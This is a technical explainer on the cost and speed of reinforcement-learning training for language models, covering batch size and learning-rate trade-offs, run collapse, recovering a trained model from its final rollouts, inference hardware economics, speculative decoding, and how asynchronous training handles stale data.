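A larger batch shortens training only if throughput grows by a larger factor than the number of responses needed. Going from 128 to 1,024 problems raised throughput by 41% and required no more responses, so the run took 29% less time. With 2,048 problems, throughput was 30% higher than with 128, but the run needed 60% more responses and took 23% longer. Doubling the batch to 256 without raising the learning rate increased throughput by 17% and the responses needed by 67%, so training took 42% longer.

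The rule is true by definition, but it separates two quantities that developers can measure and improve independently. It also applies to experiments that add hardware. In OpenAI Five's test, eight times as many machines provided about eight times the throughput, but the policy needed 3.2 times as much experience, so training was 2.5 times as fast.

Tencent's savings were smaller because the hardware stayed the same. Throughput rose only because chips generate many answers at once more efficiently than a few. In the PPO runs, collecting four times as many responses took 68 seconds instead of 39. The update calculations did not become more efficient with a larger batch. Going from 128 to 256 problems increased their duration from 101 to 209 seconds.

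Doing 15 updates instead of 120 would save much more time with more hardware. An update took about six minutes with 128 problems and 34 minutes with 1,024. If eight times as many chips could have kept the larger update to six minutes, the 15 updates would have taken 1.5 hours instead of 8.4. Nobody ran that experiment, and a few very long answers could have delayed each update however many chips there were.

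The exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals, and several runs have identical totals partly because their tests came at the same points. The run with 2,048 problems scored 79.6% at the test used for the table, so it may have passed 77% well before using 197,000 responses. The researchers also adjusted only the learning rate, and changing other settings might have kept the largest batches efficient.

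The gradient measurements support the view that the largest batches were close to a real limit. When noise dominates, doubling the batch should shrink the typical measured gradient to 71% of its length. Up to 1,024 problems per update, each doubling shrank it by nearly that much. Doubling from 2,048 to 4,096 problems shrank it only to 82%, which implies a noise scale of very roughly 30,000 responses.

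### Progress and failure in *Two Clocks*

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so many developers make several updates from each set of answers. In *Two Clocks*, Li and colleagues, a different group from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Toronto, studied the effect of larger batches in that case. They trained a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters on sets of 512, 1,536, 4,096 or 8,192 answers. In the main experiments, they split each set into eight parts and made one update from each, following the square-root rule.

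The rule keeps the total movement of the parameters the same but doesn't guarantee the same progress. Suppose each update uses *b* responses and the learning rate is *κ√b*, where *κ* is a constant. By the formula for Adam, the average movement per update is *κbG/σ*, or *κG/σ* per response, which doesn't depend on *b*. But the progress lost to curvature grows with the square of an update's length, so twice the batch means four times the cost per update and twice the cost per response. With curvature *H*, the progress per response is:

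*r(b) = r₀ − Hκ²G²b / (2σ²)*

The first term, *r₀*, is the same for every batch size. For moderate batches, the number of responses needed to reach a given accuracy is then approximately:

*N = N_min (1 + B/B_c)*

Here *B* is the number of responses in a whole set and *B_c* is the critical batch size. The equation has the same form as the trade-off formula, except that *B_c* depends on the learning rate. A higher *κ* increases the penalty from curvature and makes *B_c* smaller.

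The measurements bear this out. The table compares sets of 4,096 responses with sets of 512.

| Learning rate for sets of 512 | Extra responses needed with sets of 4,096 to reach 15% accuracy | Implied critical batch size (responses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 40% | 9,300 |
| 0.000005 | 72% | 4,000 |
| 0.00001 | 134% | 1,900 |

The critical batch sizes are rough estimates because they depend mainly on comparisons between two sizes. For the middle learning rate, a fit to all four sizes gives a critical batch size between 2,200 and 4,200 responses. Larger sets also needed more responses in tests with another dataset, a general-purpose model and a model with 7 billion parameters. However, all the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and all the tasks were mathematical.

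The second clock in the title measures how long training runs before it fails. After the first of the eight updates, the policy is slightly different from the one that wrote the answers, and it drifts further with each update. GRPO normally limits this drift with a clip, which stops a token from influencing the update once its probability has moved too far. When the researchers removed the clip, many runs collapsed. Runs with sets of 4,096 responses collapsed after 56 to 80 updates, and those with sets of 512 after 648. But at both sizes, they had used a similar number of responses by then, between about 30,000 and 50,000.

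Li and colleagues suggest that a run fails once its parameters have moved a certain distance in a consistent direction. If so, the batch size should not affect how many responses a run can use before it fails, because the square-root rule fixes the average movement per response. Of 21 runs without the clip, 18 failed, 14 of them within a factor of 1.5 of the predicted point. But individual failures are hard to predict. Two runs that differed only in their random seed lost half their accuracy after 26,000 and 86,000 responses.

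This also limits what parallel actors can achieve. If a run collapses after a certain number of responses, more actors only make it collapse sooner, and if the batch is above the critical size, the run will have learned less by then. The clip relaxes this limit, especially for large batches. With the clip, small sets could use roughly twice as many responses before failing, and runs with sets of 4,096 didn't fail within the budget of 98,000 responses at their normal learning rates.

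The researchers recommend starting with small sets and switching to large ones before the predicted failure. They used sets of 512 for the first 24,600 responses and sets of 4,096 for the rest, and came close to the results of the best fixed size, 1,536. This schedule uses experience more efficiently than large sets throughout, but it doesn't shorten the sequential part of the run, because it requires 66 sets (48 small and 18 large), compared with 64 for a run with sets of 1,536. Switching to sets of 8,192 instead of 4,096 reduces the total to 57.

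### How far the two language-model studies disagree

The results of the Tencent study and *Two Clocks* are closer than their conclusions suggest. The Tencent study reports that learning per response hardly depends on batch size up to 8,192 responses, while *Two Clocks* reports substantial losses at 4,096. But *Two Clocks* also includes a version of its experiment with one update per set of responses, as in the Tencent study. In that version, going from 512 to 4,096 responses increased the number of responses needed by 20% to 45%. Over the same range, Tencent's total rose by 20%, from 102,000 to 123,000. Tencent treated learning curves within about one percentage point of each other as equivalent, and the curves in the one-update version of *Two Clocks* were about two points apart.

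The larger losses in *Two Clocks* appeared with eight updates per set and high learning rates. At the lowest rate, the loss was about the same with eight updates as with one, so splitting the sets was not a problem in itself. But splitting makes a given learning rate effectively higher, because each update averages over an eighth as many responses. Tencent used a rate of 0.000001 for 1,024 responses per update. The lowest setting with eight updates per set in *Two Clocks* used the same rate for 64 responses, which is effectively four times as high by the square-root rule, and the highest setting was ten times higher still. The models differ too much in size and training for this comparison to be conclusive, but it fits the theory that the critical batch size shrinks as the learning rate rises.

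A developer with many actors may therefore have to choose between a high learning rate, which speeds up learning with small batches, and a lower one that allows larger batches. Neither study searched for the combination of learning rate and batch size that would finish training soonest with unlimited hardware.

### Recovering a trained model from its last batch

All these experiments rest on the assumption that a model has to learn through a long series of updates. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, found that a single late batch can be enough to reproduce the result of those updates. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 4,096 responses per step, and saved every response. They then trained the original model to imitate the responses from the final step, both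 correct and incorrect, without rewards.

After 200 updates on these 4,096 responses, the copy was within a percentage point of the fully trained model on two sets of maths problems. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, the original model was 72 points behind the trained one, and the copy, after 500 updates, was 0.9 points behind. (These gaps are averages over tests that allowed between 1 and 32 attempts per problem.)

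One step was not always enough. For SmolLM2, a smaller model trained on school maths, training on only the last step left a gap of 5.2 points, and training on the last 50 steps reduced it to 0.9. In a maze task, the fully trained policy solved 25% of mazes in one attempt, as did a copy trained on the last ten steps. A copy trained on only the last step solved 16%.

This doesn't remove the need for sequential updates, because the responses in the final batch came from a policy that had already gone through 999 of them. The first batch would have been useless, since it came from the original model, which has nothing to learn from imitating itself. When the batches were replayed in reverse order, the copy's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, while it was imitating responses from late in training. Its score fell back to 57% as it moved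 on to earlier and earlier batches.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding better responses, and that learning from them takes far less. This is useful for making a second model, which can train on stored responses without waiting for actors. They also used the last batch to train a smaller model, whose scores on two maths tests came close to those from conventional training on fresh responses from the finished model. But someone has to do the original run first. Its 1,000 updates may not have been the minimum, since the researchers didn't repeat it with larger batches.

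Whether parallel actors could find such responses without the series probably depends on what the original model can already do. On MATH-500, it solved 82% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, while the trained model solved 71% in one. Many copies of the original model, and a program that kept only correct answers, could therefore collect solutions to most problems of this kind before any update. On Knights and Knaves, the original model solved only 27% of the puzzles in 32 attempts, while a model trained on such puzzles solved 70% in one. Parallel copies of the original model would have missed many of the solutions that the trained model finds easily, unless they made far more attempts.

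## Hardware: why many slower copies cost less than one fast copy

Running more copies of a language model is usually much cheaper than speeding up each one, because copies on the same chip can share the slowest step, reading the model's weights (its parameters) from memory.

### Reading the weights once for many copies

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires a separate pass through the network. A GPU such as NVIDIA's H100 keeps the weights in 80 GB of memory beside the processor. The faster cache on the processor holds only about 50 MB, so the chip reads the weights piece by piece, overwriting old pieces as it goes. For the next token, it has to read the weights again, starting from the first layer.

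A *dense* model uses all of its parameters for every token. If it has 15 billion parameters of two bytes each, its weights take up 30 GB. A chip that reads 3 TB a second needs at least 10 milliseconds to read them, so one copy can write at most 100 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter, each token needs 30 billion operations, which take only 0.03 milliseconds on a chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the time because the chip is still reading the weights.

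If 64 copies write different answers on the same chip, the chip applies each piece of the weights to all 64 answers before it fetches the next piece. The arithmetic for all 64 takes 1.9 milliseconds, which still fits within the 10 milliseconds the chip spends reading the weights. Each copy can still write up to 100 tokens a second, so the group can write up to 6,400. The copies share one set of weights, so they don't need 64 times the memory. OpenAI Five's GPUs grouped about 60 observations in a similar way.

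Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the general formula for this simple case:

*time per token = max(pN/W, 2Nb/C)*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *W* the memory bandwidth (the bytes the chip can read per second), *b* the number of copies in the group and *C* the operations the chip can perform per second. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the time. Reading and calculating take equally long when *b = pC/(2W)*, which is 333 copies in this example.

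| Copies in the group | Time per token | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 100 |
| 64 | 10 ms | 100 | 6,400 |
| 333 | 10 ms | 100 | 33,300 |
| 1,000 | 30 ms | 33 | 33,300 |

One chip can run up to 333 copies without slowing any of them down. Beyond that, adding copies only slows the others, and the developer does better to put the extra copies on a second chip.

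### Stored context and mixture-of-experts models

Real systems fall short of these figures, partly because of stored context. To avoid repeating work, a model saves intermediate results for every earlier token and reads them back each time it generates a new one. Each answer has its own stored context, so copies can't share these reads.

If every answer in the example has 1 GB of stored context, a chip generating 64 answers together has to read 94 GB to add one token to each, which takes 31 milliseconds. Total throughput falls from 6,400 tokens a second to about 2,000. An H100 couldn't hold that much data, since its 80 GB has room for the weights and at most 50 such answers. Even with unlimited memory capacity, throughput couldn't exceed 3,000 tokens a second, because each token requires reading its own gigabyte of context.

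Long answers slow generation because the hardware must read each answer's stored context as well as the model's weights. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 36 GB for a context of 100,000 tokens. When more than seven such answers are generated together, reading their contexts takes longer than reading the weights. Some newer designs store much less. DeepSeek-V3, for example, needs about 60 KB per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2.

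Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so copies running together share fewer of the weights they read. Suppose a model uses one expert in 32. A single copy then reads about 3% of the expert weights per token, while 64 copies together read about 87% if they choose experts at random. The group reads 28 times as much as one copy to write 64 times as many tokens, so throughput only slightly more than doubles. But each token needs so little arithmetic that, if memory allows, throughput can keep growing until the group is about 32 times as large as the group at which a dense model's throughput levels off. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale*, which describes the company's open training software, reports spreading a large model's experts over 32 or more GPUs, with each expert handling tokens from all of them.

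### Measured gains

When Li and colleagues at Tencent quadrupled the batch size on the same hardware, generation throughput rose 2.29-fold in their PPO runs. It rose only 1.36-fold in their GRPO runs, with most of the gain coming from the first doubling. The chips in the GRPO runs were probably already close to their limit.

In an ideal-case calculation for a dense model with 110 billion parameters on four chips, generating 32 answers at once instead of one raises throughput 13.8-fold but makes each token take 2.32 times as long. The slowdown comes from the stored context, since the answers run to 32,000 tokens.

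Tests outside training show the same pattern. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) reports that on a small device for running models locally, going from 32 to 128 simultaneous prompts raised a Llama model's output from 184 to 558 tokens a second, but the answers took 22 seconds to finish instead of 10. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment on NVIDIA's A800 chips in which serving 48 requests at once instead of eight cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. These comparisons start at 32 and 8 requests, so they leave out the largest gains, which come from the first few copies.

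### What customers pay for speed

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues at Google, 2022) reports an early measurement of the trade-off between speed and cost, using PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, on 64 TPUs. When the chips generated 64 answers at once, each answer grew by 35 tokens a second, and the chips used 14% of their arithmetic capacity. With 512 answers at once, each grew by only 11 tokens a second, but total output rose from about 2,250 to 5,460 tokens a second. The 64-answer setup also stored the weights at lower precision, so the number of answers wasn't the only difference. Generating fewer than 64 answers at once would hardly have made each one faster, because reading the weights already took most of the time.

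AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds. The table shows prices per million output tokens in November 2026, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's price list and Anthropic's *Fast mode*.

| Service | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch (no immediate answer) | $20 | $12.50 |
| Standard | $40 | $25 |
| Fast | $80 | $50 |
| Ultrafast | $120, then $240 from March 2027 | not offered |

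Anthropic's fast mode runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast. The company doesn't offer it for batch requests, where speed would help little. The extra charge for fast mode has fallen sharply. When Anthropic introduced the mode for Claude Opus 4.6, the same speed-up cost six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

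OpenAI's fastest service uses hardware from Cerebras, which builds very large chips with fast on-chip memory. The service first ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the model's standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).

Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, because they also depend on demand and idle capacity. OpenAI takes 30% off the standard price if a customer can wait two hours for a response and 40% off for eight hours. The wait helps a company fill its groups of requests, but it also allows the company to use chips that would otherwise be idle at night.

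### How to make one copy faster

*More chips per copy.* Several chips can each hold part of the weights and read their parts at the same time. But they must combine their results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer as more chips take part. The table applies Erdil's simplified formula to the 30 GB model, assuming it has 40 layers and writes 64 answers at once.

| Chips | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second, each copy | Relative cost per token |
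|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 0 ms | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 ms | 0.3 ms | 355 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 0.6 ms | 1.0 ms | 631 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 2.2 ms | 417 | 15 |

The first increase in speed adds little to the cost, the next adds more, and 64 chips are slower than 16. The formula overestimates speed because it leaves out two delays that Erdil's full model includes. Starting each exchange takes about seven microseconds, which adds another millisecond per token in every row but the first. Moving the data also takes time, and this delay grows with the number of answers. Fast services therefore tend to use many chips and small groups of answers, both of which raise the cost per token.

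Doubling the memory bandwidth of a single chip halves the time per token as long as reading from memory is the bottleneck. For a model spread over the best number of chips, Erdil estimates that doubling the bandwidth saves only about 20% of the time, because communication between chips takes up much of it. Groq's chips read up to 80 TB a second, 24 times as much as an H100, but when Erdil compared commercial services, Groq's was only two to three times as fast as the best one on NVIDIA chips. Each Groq chip holds just 230 MB, so the 30 GB model would need about 130 of them.

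Fast memory helps less as batches grow, because a large batch already spreads each reading of the model's weights over many tokens. *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026) found this with a prototype that keeps the weights in the large caches of server processors.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It can do this because the drafted tokens already exist, as text does in pretraining. Reading the large model's weights once can therefore yield several tokens of the same answer.

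The check compares the probabilities that the two models give each drafted token. If the large model's probability *p* is at least as high as the small model's *q*, the program keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability *p/q*. For example, a token with *q* = 50% and *p* = 40% is kept 80% of the time. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does. The resulting text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. This matters in training because the policy should be updated using samples of its own behaviour.

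If each token survives with probability *α* and the draft has *γ* tokens, a round produces on average:

*(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)*

With *α* = 0.8 and drafts of four tokens, each round produces an average of 2.95 tokens. If the large model takes 10 milliseconds per pass and the small one takes 1 millisecond per token, a round lasts 14 milliseconds. Each token then takes 4.7 milliseconds, so the copy runs about twice as fast as it would without drafting. Erdil found acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. He calculates that drafting with an 8-billion-parameter model would speed up Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and raise the cost per million tokens only from $6.54 to $7.33.

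Drafting requires extra arithmetic, some of it for tokens that the check rejects. In a small group, this work uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. In the 30 GB example, 64 copies with four drafted tokens each make 256 tokens per pass, which is below the limit of 333. With 333 copies there is no spare capacity, and drafting would lower total throughput by at least a quarter. Drafting therefore helps least in large groups, where each token costs the least to generate. In training, the small model's drafts may also become less accurate as updates change the large model.

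A smaller model runs faster because it has fewer weights to read, but the speedup is smaller than the reduction in size because a large model can use more chips. In the fast setups that Pope and colleagues tested, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM took 28 milliseconds per token on 64 chips, and the 62-billion-parameter version took 11 milliseconds on 16. A smaller model is also usually less capable, and a developer training a large model can't let a small one act in its place.

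Storing each weight in one byte instead of two halves the amount of weight data that must be read, while the number of weights stays the same. This cut PaLM's time per token from 36.9 to 28.5 milliseconds without a noticeable loss of quality. Training is more sensitive to such changes, because the actors' calculations no longer quite match the learner's. Prime Intellect reduces the mismatch by using low precision in the learner as well.

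### When faster copies pay off in training

Nobody reads a training rollout as the model writes it, so generation speed matters only if something else has to wait for the rollout. Prime Intellect says it prioritises maximising throughput while keeping delays within limits. Very slow generation causes problems even when acting and learning run at the same time, because slow rollouts tend to finish in clumps, so the learner alternates between having too little work and too much.

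Suppose a batch costs $100 to generate at 100 tokens a second per copy, and its longest answer is 16,000 tokens, which takes 160 seconds. Copies that run 2.5 times as fast at twice the cost per token would add $100 and save 96 seconds. If the learner's GPUs cost $2 an hour each and would otherwise sit idle for those 96 seconds, the learner needs about 1,900 GPUs for the savings to cover the extra $100. Over 1,000 updates, the developer would spend an extra $100,000 to finish 27 hours earlier, which may be worth it for other reasons. The faster copies save less idle time if the learner can work on earlier rollouts in the meantime.

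Once a developer has more chips than the batch can use, additional hardware is better used to make each copy faster. At 333 copies per chip, 100 chips would write 33,300 answers at once, but in Tencent's GRPO runs the model learned less from each response when batches exceeded 8,192. Spreading 8,192 answers over 100 chips puts about 82 on each, and every copy still writes 100 tokens a second. Spreading them over 400 separate chips wouldn't make any copy faster, because each chip would still have to read all the weights. If the 400 chips instead work together in groups of four, each group reads the weights in a quarter of the time, and the answers finish 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast (ignoring stored context).

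## Where the time goes when language models learn by reinforcement

Such training can take only a few hundred steps. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on 128 GPUs. *Taming the Long-Tail* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run's 385 steps took 11 days. Each step, a round of generating answers and learning from them, lasted about 40 minutes on average. The developers also spent about 20 minutes testing the model after every fifth step.

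AlphaZero made 700,000 updates in nine hours of chess training. At that rate, the ByteDance run's 385 steps would take 18 seconds if each were a single update. A step can contain several updates, as in *Two Clocks*, but even with 16 per step the run would have made only about 6,000. At 40 minutes each, 700,000 steps would take 53 years, and Epoch AI's nine-month limit leaves time for about 9,900.

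### How much of a step goes to generating answers

Published figures for the share of each step spent on generation vary widely. Hu and colleagues measured about 85%. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the training system of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, gives a range of 50% to 80%, and *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 90%. *DORA* and *APRIL* both took their figures from earlier work.

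Three other papers report their own measurements. *History Doesn't Repeat Itself but Rollouts Rhyme* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers models trained on maths and programming. *SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four training methods on a small model, and *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers agents trained to fix faults in software. The table also includes Meituan's measurements.

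| Training run | Share of each step spent generating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, four training methods | 54% to 74% | Chang and colleagues |
| 32 billion parameters, 64 GPUs | 65% | *DORA* |
| 32 billion parameters, 128 GPUs | 73% | *DORA* |
| Programming, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | He and colleagues |
| Maths, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | He and colleagues |
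| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% | He and colleagues |
| Software agents, 8 billion parameters | 54% | Gao and colleagues |

Much of the variation comes from answer length. Because an actor writes tokens one at a time while the learner processes them in parallel, longer answers add more to generation time than to learning time. The share can also change within a run as answers get longer. In one run that He and colleagues describe, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps.

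Generation took a larger share of Meituan's time when the number of GPUs doubled, probably because the learner's calculations were spread over more chips while the longest answer took as long as before. The share also depends on the training method. In measurements by Chang and colleagues, generation took 66% of each step with PPO and 74% with GRPO, partly because PPO also has to train a second network that predicts rewards. Testing the model's code took 7% of each step in the programming runs, while checking maths answers took 2%. Software agents spend much of their time waiting for their environments.

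The share determines how much faster actors can help when generation and learning alternate. If generation takes a share *g* of each step and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole step speeds up by a factor of:

*1 / (1 − g + g/s)*

Doubling generation speed makes a training step 1.74 times as fast if generation takes 85% of the step's time, and 1.37 times as fast if it takes 54%.

### One slow answer in a thousand

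Suppose 1,000 actors each write one answer per update, at 100 tokens a second. Of these answers, 999 have 2,000 tokens each and take 20 seconds. The other has 20,000 tokens and takes 200 seconds. The learner then needs 20 seconds to compute the update.

In synchronous training, this step takes 220 seconds, compared with 40 seconds if all the answers were short. The long answer contains 1% of the tokens in the batch, but it leaves the actors idle for an average of 90% of the generation time. Adding a thousand actors wouldn't shorten the step, because the long answer would still take 200 seconds to generate. Actors twice as fast would cut the step to 120 seconds.

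More actors can make the steps longer. If one answer in 1,000, at random, is this long, a batch of 100 has a 10% chance of containing at least one. The chance is 63% for a batch of 1,000 and almost 100% for a batch of 10,000. The average time to generate a batch rises from 37 seconds to 134 and then to 200.

Real answers vary in length about as much as this. In Meituan's data, one answer in a hundred was more than ten times as long as the median. In most steps of the ByteDance run, a few answers reached the maximum length while most were far shorter. He and colleagues monitored a run on 64 GPUs and found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation time.

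Engineers can avoid this wait in several ways. The table applies them to the example, assuming a few spare actors can replace those still busy with long answers.

| Arrangement | Time per update | What happens to the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for every answer | 220 s | The learner uses it at once |
| Wait, with actors twice as fast | 120 s | The learner uses it at once |
| Drop unfinished answers | 40 s | It is lost |
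| Pause unfinished answers and resume them later | 40 s | It is complete after ten rounds |
| Generate and learn at the same time | 20 s | The learner uses it about ten updates after it began |

### Dropping or pausing long answers

The simplest remedy is to start more answers than the batch needs and discard the unfinished ones once the batch is full. Gao and colleagues tried this with maths agents, and found that starting more problems and more attempts at each one made generation up to 1.62 times as fast.

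But this method removes long answers in particular, and harder problems tend to need longer answers. The loss can be severe with GRPO, which learns by comparing answers to the same problem. If two of eight answers are correct but slow, dropping them leaves six wrong answers with equal scores, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Meituan's researchers argue that the longest answers are often the most valuable ones. But Zhou and colleagues saw several runs in which answers suddenly grew until all of them hit the length limit, and accuracy fell.

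APRIL, Zhou and colleagues' method, pauses unfinished answers instead. Each update uses 256 answers, eight for each of 32 problems. The system starts 512, stops as soon as 256 are complete and stores the rest. After the update it resumes the stored answers before starting new ones, so a single answer may contain text from several versions of the model. About 40% of the tokens in a typical batch came from earlier steps, but no answer contained text from more than five versions.

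In 12 comparisons with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, pausing raised the number of tokens generated per second by 22.5% on average. Final accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher on average, but two comparisons account for most of the gain, and the median difference was only 0.65 points. This is stronger evidence that pausing does no harm than that it improves learning.

Resuming an unfinished answer also takes some computation. The model computed its stored context with the old parameters, so many systems recalculate it with the new ones before continuing. They repeat this after every update, and longer unfinished answers require more recalculation.

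### Keeping several versions of the model

Meituan's system, DORA, generates each answer with a single version of the model. It divides its chips into groups that can run different versions at the same time, so a long answer continues under the version that started it while other groups begin new answers with the latest one. When only a few answers remain under an old version, DORA gathers them on fewer chips and gives the freed chips to the latest version. Because each answer keeps the same parameters, its stored context remains valid and can move with it.

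On 64 GPUs, this cut the learner's wait for generation from 14.9 minutes per step to 1.8. Because the learning itself took as long as before, the whole step became only 1.56 times as fast, compared with 1.93 times on 128 GPUs. DORA processed 17% more tokens per second than pausing and resuming did on 64 GPUs and 11% more on 128, so most of the gain came from no longer waiting for the longest answer.

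Meituan also used DORA to train a model with about 500 billion parameters on 4,096 chips. Generation was 3.6 times as fast as in its synchronous system for maths and reasoning with tools, and up to 6.2 times as fast for agents, whose answers were the longest and most uneven.

### Learning while the actors keep writing

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared synchronous with fully asynchronous training on six GPUs. In the synchronous setup, all six GPUs alternated between generating and learning, and a step took 97.0 seconds. In the asynchronous setup, four GPUs generated while two learned, and a step took 26.2 seconds.

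Instance speed still matters if the developer limits staleness. Suppose that the learner may use an answer at most *K* updates after it began, that the longest answers take a time *T*, and that the developer discards nothing. If such an answer is always in progress, the learner can make no more than *K* updates in any period of length *T*, so:

*average time per update ≥ T/K*

In the example, *T* is 200 seconds. A limit of ten updates allows the full rate of one update every 20 seconds, but with a limit of two, each update takes 100 seconds on average. Doubling the speed of each actor cuts this to 50 seconds, but adding more actors doesn't reduce it. Asynchronous training therefore weakens the dependence on instance speed by a factor of *K*, which depends on how well the model learns from old answers.

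### How DeepSeek trains

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, September 2026) describes asynchronous generation for nearly all of the company's reinforcement learning. Generating and learning take turns on the same chips. DeepSeek calls the method asynchronous because the learner doesn't wait for unfinished answers. Once enough answers are complete, the system pauses the rest at the next token, updates the model and then lets them continue.

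DeepSeek keeps the stored context of every unfinished answer and reuses it after the update, so the new version of the model continues from intermediate results that an older version computed. This saves the time needed to recalculate them but adds a further mismatch between the text and the parameters that are supposed to have produced it.

The company tried three rules for starting new answers. Adding whole batches at a time made the training measurements swing widely. Starting a new problem each time all the answers to an earlier one were complete often left the system waiting for a single slow answer. The final version counts completed answers across all problems and starts a new problem as soon as there are enough free places for all of its answers.

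Short answers finish first, so they dominate the first batches of an asynchronous run. DeepSeek discards some of them early on to keep the model from adapting too much to short answers. It can also limit how many answers from each dataset are in progress. It caps the share of old data in a batch and ignores tokens that are too stale.

### Writing the same answer faster

Speculative decoding, in which the model checks several drafted tokens in one pass, speeds up each answer without adding staleness. It helps most at the end of a synchronous step, when only a few answers are unfinished.

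Hu, Yang and colleagues train the drafting model during the run to keep its drafts accurate as the main model changes. They do this on GPUs that would otherwise be idle while the last answers are finished. Their drafting model has a single layer, which makes it 2.4 times as fast as a conventional one with about as many parameters in 24 layers, because layers have to run one after another. Training as a whole was more than 1.7 times as fast as with existing systems.

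Chang and colleagues' system, SRT, needs no drafting model because it stores earlier answers to each problem in a tree. If the model has just written a phrase that appears there, SRT proposes the words that most often followed it. This works because a run usually goes through the same problems several times, and the model tends to repeat itself. Using a similar method, He and colleagues found that 75% to 95% of the tokens in an answer could be reused from the previous pass.

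SRT made generation up to 2.08 times as fast in tests with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. With GRPO, generating a batch took 15.4 seconds instead of 31.8, and the whole step took 26.2 seconds instead of 42.9. The step became only 1.64 times as fast because the rest of it still took about 11 seconds.

### Where staleness comes from

Li, Ling and colleagues divide the staleness of an answer into two parts. *Generation staleness* builds up while the model is writing the answer, and *waiting staleness* builds up while the finished answer waits to be used. Suppose the model writes half of an answer with version 5 and half with version 7, and the learner uses it at version 10. When the answer is finished, its tokens are on average one version old, so its generation staleness is 1. It then waits for three updates, so its waiting staleness is 3 and the total is 4.

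Faster actors reduce generation staleness because the learner makes fewer updates while each answer is being written. Adding more actors doesn't reduce generation staleness, and it increases waiting staleness if they produce more answers than the learner can use. For example, if 400 completed answers are always waiting and the learner takes 100 per update, each answer waits for about four updates. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined, generation staleness stayed fairly stable while waiting staleness grew with the backlog.

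Four studies tested how much staleness language models tolerate.

| Study | Staleness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DORA* | limit of 1 or 3 updates | Both learned about as well as synchronous training over 100 steps, though somewhat more slowly with 3 |
| Li, Ling and colleagues | limits of up to 8 updates | More staleness slowed early learning, most clearly at 8 |
| Gao and colleagues | limits of 1 to 6 updates | Steps were at most 1.22 times as fast as with a limit of 1 |
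| Zhou, Li and colleagues | answers from up to 5 versions | No loss of accuracy on average |

Gao and colleagues also compared how quickly runs reached a target score. With a staleness limit of two updates, the model improved faster at first than with a limit of one, but took slightly longer to reach the target. They use a limit of one by default. OpenAI Five tolerated about 32 updates of staleness, but each of its updates changed the policy very little.

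Staleness can cancel out much of the time saved. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 41.1% on six sets of maths problems with synchronous training and 36.3% with asynchronous training. The gap was larger for a smaller model that learned to solve problems by running code, which reached 45.1% with synchronous training and 29.2% with asynchronous training. These are the best results within 300 steps, so the asynchronous runs had less time as well as older data.

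### Correcting for old data

If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to write an answer, a training program can count that answer twice to correct for the difference. This factor, called the importance ratio, is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With old data, some ratios become very large, and a few answers can dominate an update. Most methods therefore limit the ratios, but this biases the average gradient.

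*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) derives how this trade-off affects learning. If the limit controls the gradient's size however old the data is, staleness slows learning only through the bias. The paper proposes limiting the average ratio of all the answers to a problem instead of each ratio separately. Suppose four answers have ratios of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 2.8, and the limit is 1.2. A method that discards every answer above the limit would discard the last one. The proposed method keeps all four unchanged because their average is exactly 1.2.

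With their method, the bias disappears as the number of answers per problem grows, because the average ratio settles close to 1, whereas separate limits can leave some bias however many answers there are. More actors can therefore make up for some of the harm from staleness, but only if the correction's bias shrinks as they add answers.

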